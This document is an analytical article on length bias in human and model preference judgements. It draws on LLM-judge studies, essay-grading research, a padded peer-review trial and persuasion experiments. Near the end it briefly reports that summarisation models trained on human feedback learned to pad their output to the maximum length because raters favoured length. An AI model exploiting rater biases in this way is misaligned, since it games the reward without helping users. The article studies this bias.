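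| Instruction to GPT-4 | Win rate with human judges | Win rate with GPT-4 as judge | GPT-4 as judge, after length control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Quality Enhancement | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

GPT-4's figures are within about five percentage points of the human ones before length control, but differ from them by 7 to 24 points afterwards. Hu and colleagues conclude that length strongly affects human preference and that correcting for it after the fact is unreliable.

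Their comparison doesn't fully support that conclusion. The corrected figure estimates what would happen if the answers were equally long, but the human judges saw answers of different lengths. If the judges favoured length for its own sake, a good correction should move the figures away from their choices. To judge the correction, we would need to know how much of the human preference was bias, and we can't learn that from this comparison.

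Even so, the result for Quality Enhancement suggests that the correction goes too far. People preferred Quality Enhancement answers to ordinary ones more often than they preferred merely detailed answers to ordinary ones. Length control reversed that order and left the Quality Enhancement answers with no advantage over the ordinary ones.

Very long answers fared even worse. GPT-4's answers averaging 913 words won 67% of comparisons before length control and 36% after it, while its answers averaging 146 words rose from 21% to 44%. Some of this reversal may be an artefact. The ordinary answers averaged 364 words, so there must have been few pairs that matched a 900-word answer with an ordinary answer of similar length. The regression therefore had to extrapolate from pairs with large length gaps to estimate the result at a gap of zero.

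### Splitting quality into desirability and information

Hu and colleagues also asked what it is about longer answers that judges like. Their division of quality into desirability and information mass rests on an assumption about how the two combine:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability, the part meant not to depend on length, is defined as the probability that a judge accepts the response. Information mass is measured by conditional entropy, roughly how much of the text a reader couldn't have predicted from what came before. Repeating a paragraph adds many words but almost no entropy.

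One experiment tested the role of desirability by having GPT-4 write answers with various faults while keeping their entropy close to that of its ordinary answers. Biased, contradictory, illogical and offensive answers all won far less than half of their comparisons. So did verbose answers, which were filled with broad, unrelated details. Answers written to be logical won more than half. GPT-4 also judged all the comparisons. It usually rejected the verbose answers, which shows that at least this judge doesn't reward every kind of extra text.

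The longest answers expose a weakness in the split between desirability and information mass. From the second-longest group of answers to the longest, the entropy per answer rose from 0.622 to 0.635, but the win rate fell. Hu and colleagues explain that excessive length can reduce desirability, for example by making an answer less consistent. That is plausible, but it means desirability isn't independent of length. Desirability also seems to account for whatever information mass can't explain, so it is hard to say what result would count against the theory.

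Entropy is also a poor measure of thoroughness, because irrelevant facts raise it too. Two answers can have the same information mass even if one has twice as much useful information.

The split is even less conclusive about human raters. The 25 specialists judged concise, detailed and Quality Enhancement answers, which differ in information as well as length. Hu and colleagues report no human judgements of the repeated or verbose answers, which would separate the effect of added words from that of added information. People may reject padding as firmly as GPT-4 did, or they may be more easily swayed by it.

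A preference for detailed answers also doesn't show that the specialists used the detail. In the causal diagram, content affects the label if a specialist used the detail, but length affects it if the specialist merely assumed that the fuller answer was better. Human and GPT-4 win rates that are only a few points apart don't show which explanation is right, because two judges can agree for different reasons.

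### The assumptions each method needs

| Method | What it assumes | How the assumption can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the longer answer's win share with 50% | The longer answer is better in half of the pairs | Stronger models write more, or weak answers are short refusals |
| Compare it with the expected share | An outside judge knows which answer is better and doesn't favour length, and raters are equally accurate on long and short answers | The outside judge likes detail, or raters miss errors in long answers |
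| Add length to the regression, as Arena does | For any two models, a longer answer isn't also a better one, and the effect of length follows the shape of the formula | A model writes more on prompts where it has more to offer, or extra length stops helping beyond some point |
| Set the length difference to zero, as AlpacaEval does | The same as for Arena's regression, and enough pairs have similar lengths | One model's answers are almost always far longer than the baseline's |
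| Split quality into desirability and information mass | Entropy tracks what a reader can use, and desirability doesn't depend on length | An answer contains new but irrelevant facts, or loses consistency as it grows |

Collecting more votes of the same kind would make any of these estimates more precise, but it wouldn't make the assumptions true.

An experiment can avoid some of these assumptions by deliberately varying length. If researchers randomly choose which version of an answer a rater sees, neither the prompt nor the model determines its length, and any effect on the raters' choices must come from what the researchers changed. LMSYS listed randomised trials of length and formatting among its plans in 2024. Such a trial still needs equally useful short and long versions, which are difficult to write. Hu and colleagues warn that cutting or expanding an answer to fit a set length can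 change its meaning or quality.

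## What did research on essay grading find about length?

Researchers in educational testing have dealt with the same confound since the 1960s. Longer exam essays tend to get higher scores, and the scores alone don't show whether examiners are rewarding better essays or just more writing. Unlike most preference datasets, some essay studies test the writers' ability separately, and some have different kinds of raters judge the same texts.

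### Predicting scores by counting words

In December 1964 Ellis Page's group at the University of Connecticut started Project Essay Grade, an attempt to grade school essays by computer. *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* distinguished "trins" from "proxes". A trin is an intrinsic quality that a teacher cares about, such as apt word choice. A prox is something a computer can count that tends to go with it, such as the proportion of uncommon words. The program used only proxes, and its task was to reproduce the teachers' judgements, not necessarily the way they reached them.

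In Page's study, at least four teachers judged each of 272 essays by high-school students, and a regression found the combination of 30 proxes that best predicted their judgements. The number of words alone had a correlation of 0.32 with the judgements, compared with 0.51 for average word length. But when the regression considered all 30 proxes together, essay length had the largest weight. The combined prediction had a correlation of 0.71 with the judgements.

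Length remained a standard example of a prox. Page's team tuned a later version of the program on 1,014 essays. Education Week (1995) reported on that version and explained proxes by noting that raters tend to give longer essays higher scores.

The testing company ETS developed a rival system, e-rater, and studied its scores on essays from the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers (Chodorow and Burstein, 2004, *Beyond Essay Length*). The 1999 version explained little of the variation in human scores beyond what length predicted. A 2001 version did better and depended less on length, because it relied more on topical content and on the complexity and diversity of vocabulary. Even after the study controlled for length, human readers gave different scores to native speakers of Spanish, Arabic and Japanese, so the readers were responding to more than length.

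Length alone was a strong predictor of human scores. According to a later review of this work, a formula using only the word count and its square explained 53% of the variance in those scores, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.73. The squared term lets the predicted score level off or fall as essays get longer, much like the curves for model responses. Reward models are trained to do much the same task as these early graders, which is to predict human judgments of a text.

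### The dispute over the SAT essay

The argument became public in 2005, when the College Board added a 25-minute essay to the SAT, its US college admissions test. Salon (2005) reported that Les Perelman, a director of undergraduate writing at MIT, reviewed more than 50 sample essays that the College Board had released for students and graders. In *New SAT*, an opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, he wrote that he could guess an essay's score from its length, even from across a room. Columbia Journalism Review's *Obfuscate Your Way to the Top* reports his findings that essays of about 100 words typically got the lowest score, those of about 400 got the highest, and anyone grading by length alone would be right over 90% of the time.

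The samples were a poor basis for that figure. The College Board had used some of them to train graders, and people tend to choose clear cases for training. A long, well-argued essay that is obviously a 6 makes a better example than a short one that graders might disagree about.

In *Does Quantity Equal Quality?*, the College Board researchers Kobrin, Deng and Shaw analysed 2,820 ordinary test essays from the first three sittings. The essays averaged 290 words, and two trained readers had given each one a combined score of up to 12. The correlation between word count and score was 0.62, ranging from 0.57 to 0.68 across six essay questions. Word count explained 39% of the variance in scores, which is a lot for something a reader can estimate at a glance, but much less than Perelman claimed.

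Kobrin and colleagues replied that developing a point of view, which the scoring criteria explicitly reward, takes a certain length. They pointed to an essay of only 220 words that scored 11. But a few such exceptions are unsurprising with a correlation of 0.62, and readers could still have given other essays credit for length alone.

One of their analyses comes closer to testing that possibility. Some students believed that reaching the second page would impress the readers, and essays that did averaged 7.4 points, compared with 5.3 for the rest. After Kobrin and colleagues adjusted for word count, the gap shrank to 0.7 points. Large handwriting can push an essay onto a second page without adding words, so some of the remaining gap may be credit for looking long. The adjustment may also have missed part of the effect of word count, if scores don't rise with it in a straight line.

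In 2010 Milo Beckman, a student, collected line counts and scores for 115 SAT essays after scoring higher on a second essay that he considered longer but worse than his first. He told reporters that the odds of finding such a strong correlation between length and score by chance were 10 to the power of −18, according to UPI (2010). That rules out luck, but the longer essays may still have been better. The College Board replied in Good Morning America's *Has Teen Unlocked the Secret to a Better SAT Score?* that longer samples often convey more nuanced and persuasive arguments.

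In a later book chapter, *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*, Perelman concluded that the strong link between length and score comes from asking people to write very quickly about something they may never have considered. He compared results from writing tasks with different time limits. Length accounted for 40% to 60% of the variance in scores when students had 25 minutes, about 20% when they had an hour, and 10% or less when they had 72 hours. For untimed psychology essays with a limit of 1,250 words, it accounted for 1.7%.

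The comparison involves different students, questions and graders, so time may not be the only cause. Word limits also weaken the correlation, because if nearly every student writes between 1,000 and 1,250 words, length varies too little to predict much, even if graders strongly prefer long essays. Still, the range from 60% to almost nothing is a good reason not to treat any one correlation as a general fact about human readers.

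### When writing more is part of the skill

Agreement with human scores can't show whether length deserves credit. Perelman quotes two e-rater researchers, Attali and Burstein, conceding that scoring by length alone could agree with human scores almost as well as human scorers agree with each other, but would clearly not be valid. A test is valid if it measures what it claims to measure, which testing researchers call the construct. The construct might be the ability to argue a case or to write in a foreign language.

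Length is construct-relevant if producing more text is part of the skill being tested, and construct-irrelevant otherwise. In a timed test of French, a learner who writes 300 words has shown more fluency than one who writes 100, but in a test of summarising, the extra words should earn no credit. The distinction still matters for automated scoring. In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) examine how robust scoring systems that use language models are to construct-irrelevant features.

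Extra length can be construct-relevant without making an essay more thorough. Suppose the second half of the learner's 300 words repeats the argument of the first half in new sentences. A reader who wants to know about the topic gains nothing from the second half, but an examiner gets more evidence of the learner's grammar and vocabulary.

Some ways of adding length are harder to defend, whatever the test is meant to measure. Bejar, VanWinkle and colleagues (2013), in *Length of Textual Response as a Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategy*, looked for "shell language", stock phrasing that would fit almost any essay. They tested a program for detecting it on more than 200,000 essays from the GRE, an admissions test for graduate study, then used the program to select essays for rescoring. They found no evidence that shell language had affected the original scores. The test's trained readers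 apparently weren't easily impressed by this filler, although shell language is only one way to pad an essay.

In *Wordiness*, Powers (2005) reviewed research on essay length and suggested ways to study whether length threatens a test's validity. Most of the studies had found correlations between 0.50 and 0.70 between length and score. He recommended correlational studies as well as experiments, which could show more firmly what causes the scores.

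### What trained raters reward beyond language ability

Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?*, ran a large correlational study and an experiment to find out whether raters use length as a sensible guide to quality or whether it biases their judgement.

The correlational study used essays from a project that had tested 2,722 upper-secondary students in Germany and Switzerland. The students had 30 minutes to write an argumentative essay in English about whether a teacher's ability to relate well to students matters more than knowledge of the subject. The 2,389 usable essays averaged 311 words and ranged from 41 to 727. Two highly experienced ETS raters scored each essay from 0 to 5 on the standard TOEFL criteria, which reward organisation, development, specific examples and accurate English.

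Fleckenstein and colleagues then estimated each student's English proficiency from their school grade, reading comprehension, listening comprehension and confidence in writing English. More proficient students tended to write more, but the correlation was only 0.36. Proficiency and background variables such as gender and cognitive ability explained 38% of the variance in essay scores. Adding length raised this figure to 62%.

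Fleckenstein and colleagues found that among students equally proficient in English, essays that were 82 words longer (one standard deviation) scored about 0.3 points higher. The difference was about 0.4 points without controlling for proficiency, so most of the association between length and score remained after accounting for it.

They suggest that this could indicate bias, but their control, like Arena's score for each model, describes the writer, whereas the raters judged a single piece of writing. If two students know English equally well, the one with more to say about teachers may write a longer essay that is also better under the TOEFL criteria. Another limitation, which Fleckenstein and colleagues acknowledge, is that none of the four measures directly tests grammar, vocabulary or writing. Some of the extra 24% could therefore be deserved credit for development, but the study can't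 show how much.

### Why the trainee teachers scored longer essays lower

The raters in the experiment were 84 university students training to be teachers, none of whom had rated essays of this type before. Each rated nine essays from a pool of 45, using the same TOEFL criteria as the professionals. The nine covered every combination of three lengths and three professional scores. Fleckenstein and colleagues chose only essays that both professionals had given the same score.

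| Professional score | Short essays | Medium-length essays | Long essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.33 | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| 3 | 3.04 | 3.15 | 2.85 |
| 4 | 3.95 | 3.58 | 3.76 |
| All | 3.11 | 2.78 | 2.70 |

*Average scores from the trainee teachers in Fleckenstein and colleagues' experiment*

The trainees largely agreed with the professionals about which essays were good. But among essays with the same professional score, they rated the long ones 0.41 points lower than the short ones on average. Most of this difference came from the weakest essays, where it was 0.84 points, compared with 0.19 in the two better groups.

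This result is evidence against the idea that untrained raters simply reward length and that training corrects this. If that were true, the trainees should have scored long essays higher than the professionals did. Fleckenstein and colleagues also cite two comparisons of experienced and novice raters in which the experienced raters' scores correlated slightly more strongly with length.

The trainees may have penalised length, ignored it or rewarded it less than the professionals did, and the experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities. It held quality constant by using the professionals' scores, which may already include credit for length. Suppose the professionals add half a point to long essays for length alone. If a long essay and a short one both received a 3, the long one would be worth only 2.5 on its other merits. A trainee who ignores length should then score the short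 one half a point higher, and even a trainee who adds 0.1 for length would score it 0.4 higher.

Fleckenstein and colleagues consider whether only the professionals were biased, but find it implausible that beginners would be less biased than highly trained experts. That argument isn't strong, because beginners can be worse judges and still be less inclined to reward length, especially if, as Fleckenstein and colleagues note, the professionals' training had taught them to value length in argumentative essays. But if the professionals had added a fixed bonus for length, the difference would have been about the same at every level of quality, and it was much larger for weak essays. Fleckenstein and colleagues' suggestion that language teachers focus on mistakes helps to explain this, because a long essay in poor English can contain more mistakes.

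The selection of essays may also have contributed. The original collection had only 15 long essays with a score of 2, compared with 147 short ones, but the trainees saw one of each. The essays were also written by language learners. Fleckenstein and colleagues knew of only two earlier experiments on length and teachers' overall judgements, and in both, longer texts received higher grades.

### What made length and appearance matter less

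Training has reduced a related effect, in which readers score typed essays lower than handwritten ones. In *Will They Think Less of My Handwritten Essay If Others Word Process Theirs?*, Farnum, Fowles and colleagues (1992) had readers score handwritten and typed versions of the same essays. The study used two essays from each of 32 students, and the handwritten versions scored higher, according to *A Comparison of Word-Processed and Handwritten Essays From a Standardized Writing Assessment* (Wolfe, Bolton and colleagues, 1993). Writing researchers who examined the papers noticed that the typed versions looked shorter. The team then warned readers about this, trained them on both formats and double-spaced the typed copies, which reduced the difference in scores but didn't eliminate it.

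Russell and Tao's *The Influence of Computer-Print on Rater Scores* also found that handwritten versions scored higher than typed ones. These experiments are unusual because they changed how long an essay looked without changing its words. But errors are also easier to see in type than in untidy handwriting, so apparent length was probably only part of the cause. When Wolfe and colleagues copied 157 essays from one format to the other, the copies scored about a quarter of a point lower than the originals, whether the copies were typed or handwritten. If looking longer were the main advantage of handwriting, the handwritten copies should have scored higher than their typed originals.

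Fleckenstein and colleagues mention a proposal to train raters on examples that vary in length at every score level. A rater who has seen a short essay that earned a 5 and a long one that earned a 2 should be less likely to use length as a shortcut. The proposal is sensible, but the comparisons of experienced and novice raters suggest that ordinary training may make raters rely more on length. Telling raters what to ignore may not be enough either. In another study they cite, trainee teachers who were told to grade only the content still marked essays down for spelling, grammar and punctuation.

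Testers can also replace a single overall score with analytic scales, which rate each quality separately. In research on primary-school writing that Fleckenstein and colleagues describe, length correlated at 0.62 with both the overall score and the content score, but at only 0.09 with the score for grammar and spelling. Length evidently didn't improve raters' opinion of every quality, but the scales couldn't show whether raters gave high content scores because of the ideas or the word count.

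Ratings on separate scales may also influence one another through a halo effect, in which the quality of one feature changes how a rater judges another. In *Pursuing fair writing assessment* (2026), Trüb, Lohmann and colleagues had 200 trainee teachers rate texts by sixth-grade learners of English on nine qualities. Spelling and vocabulary had the most influence on the other ratings. *Judgment accuracy in primary school EFL writing assessment* (2025), by Trüb, Möller and colleagues, found that trainee teachers judged level of detail less accurately than vocabulary, spelling or grammar. Level of detail is the quality closest to thoroughness, so separate ratings of thoroughness may not be reliable.

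Raters may judge essays more accurately when they take more time. In *Testing teacher judgments comprehensively*, Lohmann, Lötscher and colleagues (2025) analysed 6,300 judgements by 315 trainee teachers and found that those who took longer and moved back and forth between essays more often were more accurate. These trainees may have been more conscientious, since nobody assigned them to work slowly. Halo effects were present but much smaller than the trainees' ability to tell good essays from bad. Trainees who reported more experience of assessing texts tended to be slightly less accurate, which is another sign that experience alone does not make raters accurate.

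### What carries over to comparing model responses

The strongest argument for crediting length in an exam is that writing 400 words of English in half an hour is an achievement for a learner, and part of what the examiner wants to measure. This doesn't apply to a language model, which can produce 400 words in seconds. The person who asked the question isn't testing the model's fluency. They need content they can use, which an examiner rarely needs from an essay.

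The trainee teachers seem to have marked weak essays down partly because longer ones had more visible errors. A current model writing in English makes few grammatical mistakes, so padding may hurt its ratings less. It can still make factual errors, but these can be hard to spot in fluent prose. The ungrammatical answers in the Indian-language study are more like the weak student essays.

Essay scores are also a poor guide to the size of any effect of length on preference labels. Examiners usually score one essay at a time against written criteria, whereas a rater comparing responses sees the difference in length directly. That could make the rater more likely to favor the longer response, or make padding easier to notice.

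The findings about training apply to preference labels too, at least as a warning. Developers can't assume that crowdworkers favour length and experts don't, because people may learn to favour it from their guidelines and examples. Comparing crowdworkers' labels with an expert panel's isn't enough to measure the crowdworkers' length bias, since the experts may be the ones who favour length.

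## Do people give credit for length that adds no information?

People sometimes reward padding, even when they are experts in the subject. In a randomised trial at a machine-learning conference, evaluators scored peer reviews about half a point higher on a seven-point scale when researchers had added enough useless text to nearly triple the reviews' length. The experiment with trainee teachers matched long and short essays using professional scores, which may already have included credit for length. The conference trial avoided this problem because its long reviews were the short ones with filler added.

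It is less clear why padding raises ratings. Evaluators may credit the writer with more effort or knowledge, or assume that a long text contains a strong or complete argument. These explanations lead to different predictions about when raters of model responses will favour length.

### Padded reviews at a machine-learning conference

The trial, described in *Peer reviews of peer reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2025), took place at NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine learning conference. Reviewers there fill in text boxes for a summary, strengths and weaknesses, and questions, and also answer multiple-choice questions. Goldberg and colleagues picked ten papers, chose one review of each at random, and wrote a longer version by hand. They repeated each box's heading as an opening sentence, restated the summary in other boxes, wrote out the text of the multiple-choice questions, and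 copied in the paper's abstract. The original reviews had roughly 200 to 300 words (268 on average), and the padded ones had 600 to 850 (755 on average).

Of the 458 evaluators, 334 had worked on the conference as reviewers and 124 as meta-reviewers, who oversee the reviews of several papers. They knew the research area but hadn't handled the paper they were given. Each received one paper with either the original or the padded review, assigned at random, so about 23 people scored each version. They knew the study was about evaluating reviews, but not that it was about length.

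The padded reviews scored 4.29 on average and the originals 3.73. Goldberg and colleagues tested the difference with a Mann-Whitney statistic. They compared each score for a padded review with each score for the original of the same review, and calculated how often the padded version scored higher, counting ties as half. The result was 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 0.69); it would be about 0.5 if padding made no difference. They also shuffled the evaluators between the two versions 20,000 times, and almost none of the shuffles produced a difference as large as the real one (p < 0.0001).

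Evaluators also scored each review on four criteria, and padding raised all four.

| Score | Scale | Increase from padding | How often the padded version scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 7 points | 0.56 | 64% |
| Coverage | 5 points | 0.83 | 71% |
| Constructiveness | 5 points | 0.37 | 60% |
| Substantiation | 5 points | 0.31 | 59% |
| Understanding | 5 points | 0.25 | 57% |

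*Results from Goldberg and colleagues, with ties counted as half*

Scores for coverage, meaning whether a review deals with everything it should, rose more than three times as much as scores for understanding. Coverage is the criterion closest to thoroughness, so many evaluators apparently mistook verbosity for thoroughness.

The evaluators already had the paper, so repeating its abstract in the review told them nothing new. The abstract is still an accurate summary, and an evaluator who judged coverage by whether each box was full had some reason to prefer the padded version. But this can't easily explain the increase in constructiveness, which concerns feedback to the authors, because repeating their own abstract to them isn't feedback.

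Senior evaluators also gave padded reviews higher scores. Padding raised meta-reviewers' scores by 0.39 points and reviewers' by 0.58, and the confidence intervals overlap so much that the real effects may be the same. For comparison, Goldberg and colleagues also found that authors scored reviews recommending acceptance of their own papers 1.41 points higher than reviews recommending rejection, after matching the reviews on length and on other people's opinion of them. Padding had about 40% of the effect of self-interest, which is large for text that adds no information.

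### How far the trial applies to preference labels

The 64% figure compares scores from different people, each of whom saw only one version, so it is not a win share. A rater who saw both versions side by side would notice that they contain the same points, and might choose the shorter one to avoid reading everything twice. GPT-4 usually chose the shorter one when Hu and colleagues gave it pairs with repeated text, but people may not.

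Goldberg and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluators were volunteers who knew they were in an experiment and might have tried harder if the scores had had consequences. The trial also used only ten reviews and one level of padding, which added 487 words on average, so it can't show whether 50 extra words would have any effect or whether 2,000 would annoy people. The readers of GRE essays in Bejar and colleagues' study apparently gave no credit for stock phrases, so the kind of filler or the readers' training may also matter.

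Even with these limits, the difference in scores is length bias in the strict sense, because both versions had the same useful content by design, apart from the small doubt about the abstracts. Counts of chosen responses cannot establish this. In a later conference summary, Goldberg and colleagues argue that the same bias can make language models seem more effective than they are in studies of language models in peer review.

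### Credit for apparent effort

Conference reviewers work without pay, and a long review makes its writer look conscientious. An evaluator who values conscientiousness may give the review a higher score without finding anything useful in the extra text. This would be an example of the effort heuristic. Kruger and colleagues ran three experiments on the heuristic. Participants judged a poem in the first and paintings in the second, and both experiments produced evidence for it.

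Later attempts to repeat these experiments have had uneven results. In *"The Effort Heuristic" Revisited*, Ziano, Yeung and colleagues (2023) first used participants from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and confirmed the finding for paintings but not for the poem. They then revised the poem experiment and ran it on Prolific, with mixed results. FORRT's *The effort heuristic*, a page in an online catalogue of replications, lists the overall outcome as mixed.

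The poem is the only written work in the two experiments, so the weaker of the two findings is also the more relevant one for preference labels. It may be weaker because people have less need to guess at the quality of a text they can read in a minute. If so, the heuristic might influence raters more when they judge 800 words about tax law than when they judge a short poem, but neither experiment tested this.

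Cho and Schwarz found that what participants inferred from effort depended on whether they judged the artist's talent before or after the quality of the work. Annotation forms often ask about several qualities in turn, and the order of those questions might have a similar effect.

People can give credit for effort only if they know about it. In *Work More, Then Feel More*, people who had put more effort into writing an advertising slogan rated their own slogan at 4.84, compared with 3.95 for people who had put in less. But 24 independent judges rated the two sets of slogans almost equally, at 2.54 and 2.48. A slogan's length doesn't show how long it took to write. A longer text seems to show more effort, so a writer who spends an hour cutting a text from 800 words to 200 removes the evidence of that work.

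### Length as a substitute for weighing the arguments

Research on persuasion suggests an explanation that doesn't involve effort. The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo proposed that people examine the arguments in a message only if they are motivated and able to, and otherwise respond to more superficial features. *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak' Arguments* (2002) gives the example that people have more reason to check the arguments carefully when buying a house than when buying detergent.

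People who have little reason to weigh a message's arguments can be swayed by superficial features, such as the number of arguments. In 1984 Petty and Cacioppo found that people with little involvement in an issue agreed more with a message that contained nine arguments than with one that contained three. Nine arguments can contain more information than three, so this result doesn't quite show that people give credit for padding.

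Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, came closer by presenting the same three arguments in long and short versions. First, 120 psychology students spent two minutes listing what they knew about preserving the environment and two more listing what they had done about it. One to two weeks later, each student read an interview in which a biology graduate student argued against preservation. The arguments were either strong, with evidence from sources such as the Wall Street Journal, or weak, with support such as the opinion of a friend's father who was on the board of a car company. The long arguments averaged about 160 words and the short ones about 80. The long versions had somewhat more detail, but readers in a pretest rated the two versions as similar in strength.

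| What students could recall about the issue | After long arguments | After short arguments | After strong arguments | After weak arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 5.4 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| A moderate amount | 4.1 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| A lot | 3.5 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 2.8 |

*Average opinion afterwards, from 1 (very favourable to preservation) to 15 (very unfavourable), calculated from the group averages in Wood and colleagues. A higher number means that the students moved closer to the speaker.*

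Among students who could recall little, long arguments moved opinion 1.5 points further than short ones, while strong arguments did no better than weak ones. Among students who could recall a lot, length made almost no difference and strength made a difference of 1.1 points. Wood and colleagues expected this pattern, but the evidence for it is thin. The effect of length was significant in the first group and not in the others, but the difference between the groups was not significant. With 8 to 14 students for each combination of knowledge, length and strength, chance could account for part of the pattern.

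Wood and colleagues suggest that people learn from experience that strong messages tend to be longer and more detailed, and then use length as a sign of strength. The rule is reasonable. Goldberg and colleagues cite a finding that accepted journal articles with longer peer reviews later received more citations, which may mean that longer reviews are better on average. But people who rely on the rule will still overrate text that has been padded.

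### Why the experts may still have rewarded padding

On Wood and colleagues' account, the NeurIPS evaluators should have resisted padding because they knew the field. One reason they didn't may be that they had little motivation to use that knowledge, since they were unpaid volunteers and their scores had no consequences.

The task was also different, because Wood and colleagues mainly measured whether students changed their opinion of preservation, whereas the evaluators judged the quality of someone's work. Students in the 1985 experiment did make that kind of judgement too, and they rated the speaker as more expert when his arguments were long. According to the group averages, the difference was about 2.2 points on a 15-point scale among students who could recall a lot, and close to zero among those who could recall little.

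So the best-informed students weren't persuaded by the longer arguments, but they seem to have thought more highly of whoever wrote them. The NeurIPS evaluators may have reacted similarly. Preference labeling is closer to their task than to the students' opinions, since a label records which response the rater thinks is better, not whether the rater agrees with it. Knowing the subject may therefore protect raters from false conclusions better than from padding. This reading is tentative because the difference between the groups of students in perceived expertise wasn't significant either, and length had no significant effect on how sound they thought the arguments were.

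The less informed students did not, on average, rate the speaker as more expert when his arguments were long. This is evidence against the explanation that long arguments persuaded them by making him seem knowledgeable.

### Longer explanations from language models

These experiments all used texts that people had written, or that readers believed people had written. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues tested explanations that readers knew came from a language model. Each of 179 participants saw a model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Some participants had multiple-choice exam questions and others had trivia.

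The explanations came in three lengths. The model wrote the long ones without any instruction about length and the short ones in as few words as possible. The shortest contained only a statement of confidence, with no reasons. For GPT-3.5, the median lengths were 115, 34 and 9 words. Steyvers and colleagues also varied the stated confidence, so that low, medium and high confidence each appeared at every length.

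Participants were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with none, and more confident still when the explanations were long. The Bayes factor was over 100 for the first difference and 25 for the second. A factor of 25 means that the results were 25 times as probable if the extra length affected confidence as if it didn't.

Steyvers and colleagues measured how well participants could tell right answers from wrong ones by the probability that a participant rated a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing would give 50%. Participants scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with bare statements of confidence, and the Bayes factor moderately favoured no real difference between the two. The models' internal probabilities separated right from wrong answers much better, at about 75% to 78%, so the text participants read left out information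 that could have helped them.

The extra text contained reasons, so it wasn't padding in the NeurIPS sense. One explanation described why two carts that collide and stick together must move at the same velocity, which a student might find useful. But participants had to judge whether the answer was right, and the reasons didn't help them do that, because they raised confidence in wrong answers as well as right ones.

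Most participants knew little about the subjects, so they were more like the students who could recall little about preservation. On multiple-choice questions, participants gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Paid raters are often in a similar position when a prompt falls outside their expertise.

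### Which explanation fits

The explanations differ in what the rater infers from length, and therefore in what should weaken the effect.

| What the rater infers from length | What should weaken the effect |
|---|---|
| The writer worked hard | Knowing that a machine produced the text in seconds |
| The arguments are strong | Knowing the subject and having a reason to use that knowledge |
| The writer is knowledgeable | Separate evidence of how often the writer is right |
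| Everything necessary is there | A list of the specific points to check for |

Effort should matter much less for model responses than for peer reviews, since writing an extra 500 words takes a language model almost no effort. Neither of the two main experiments tests this prediction. People wrote the NeurIPS reviews, and the trial took place months before ChatGPT's release, so evaluators had little reason to suspect a machine. The participants in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment knew that a model had written the explanations, but the experiment had no comparison group that believed a person had written them. Length still raised participants' confidence, so either something other than effort was responsible or people credit machines with effort out of habit.

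Coverage scores rose the most at NeurIPS, which also suggests that evaluators weren't only rewarding effort. Evaluators who wanted to reward hard work would have had no particular reason to do so under coverage, but a larger increase there makes sense if they saw full boxes and assumed that the review had dealt with everything. Repetition may also have contributed, because a claim feels more familiar when people meet it twice, and people who aren't paying close attention can mistake familiarity for merit.

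A direct test would show raters the original and padded versions of the same texts, telling half of the raters that a person wrote them and the other half that a model did. If padding raised scores by 0.5 among those who believed the writer was human and by 0.1 among the rest, a plausible explanation would be that raters reward effort. The difference could also arise because raters have learned that models often pad their answers, and so no longer treat length as a sign of strong arguments when a model is the writer.

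Researchers could separate these two possibilities by keeping the text fixed and changing only how long raters think it took to write. If the same 200-word response scores higher when raters think the model spent ten minutes on it rather than two seconds, they are giving credit for effort. If the score stays the same but padding still raises it, they are responding to length for some other reason.

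## What happens when people judge again after the lengths are changed?

Lawyers comparing two legal documents preferred the one written to a higher standard in 70% of comparisons. When researchers reversed which document was longer and asked lawyers to judge again, that figure fell to 44%. The lawyers' original preference therefore depended heavily on the document's length, or on something that came with its length. The experiment can't fully separate the two, because a language model lengthened the weaker document by rewriting it, which may also have improved it.

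In length-controlled re-annotation, researchers collect new human judgements on pairs of responses whose lengths have been deliberately matched, reversed or otherwise changed. Unlike Arena's regressions, this shows directly how people judge the changed pairs, but producing or selecting those pairs can change more than length.

### An early control for length

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 2020) trained language models to write summaries of Reddit posts that people would prefer. Their raters tended to prefer longer summaries, and according to OpenAI's *learning to summarize with human feedback*, the models learned to write summaries of the maximum length allowed. The limit was only 48 tokens.

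Raters preferred the larger model's summaries to human-written ones about 70% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues then fitted a regression to the raters' choices and used it to estimate that the rate would be about 65% if the summaries were equally long. Length therefore explained about a quarter of the model's 20-point lead over an even split, and about a third of its lead over a model of the same size that had learned only from human-written summaries.

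The 65% is a prediction, since nobody judged the summaries again at equal length. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) made a similar calculation and warned that it is imperfect because it assumes the regression correctly estimates how length affects preference.

A second comparison in the 2020 study shows how such a control can mislead. Raters scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7. Summaries that were just the first three sentences of the article averaged 6.23, while the much shorter reference summaries written by humans averaged 5.54. A regression predicted that the three-sentence summaries would average only 5.68 if they were as short as the references, so length seemed to account for about 80% of the difference.

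Stiennon and colleagues then read the 20 of the 143 cases in which a rater had scored the three sentences at least three points higher than the reference summary. The reference summary left out a key point in 13 of them and contained information that wasn't in the article in 10. Removing these 20 cases would have shrunk the gap by about 0.5 points, so most of the gap came from cases in which the raters had good reasons for their choice. The regression had attributed much of the references' poor quality to their length.

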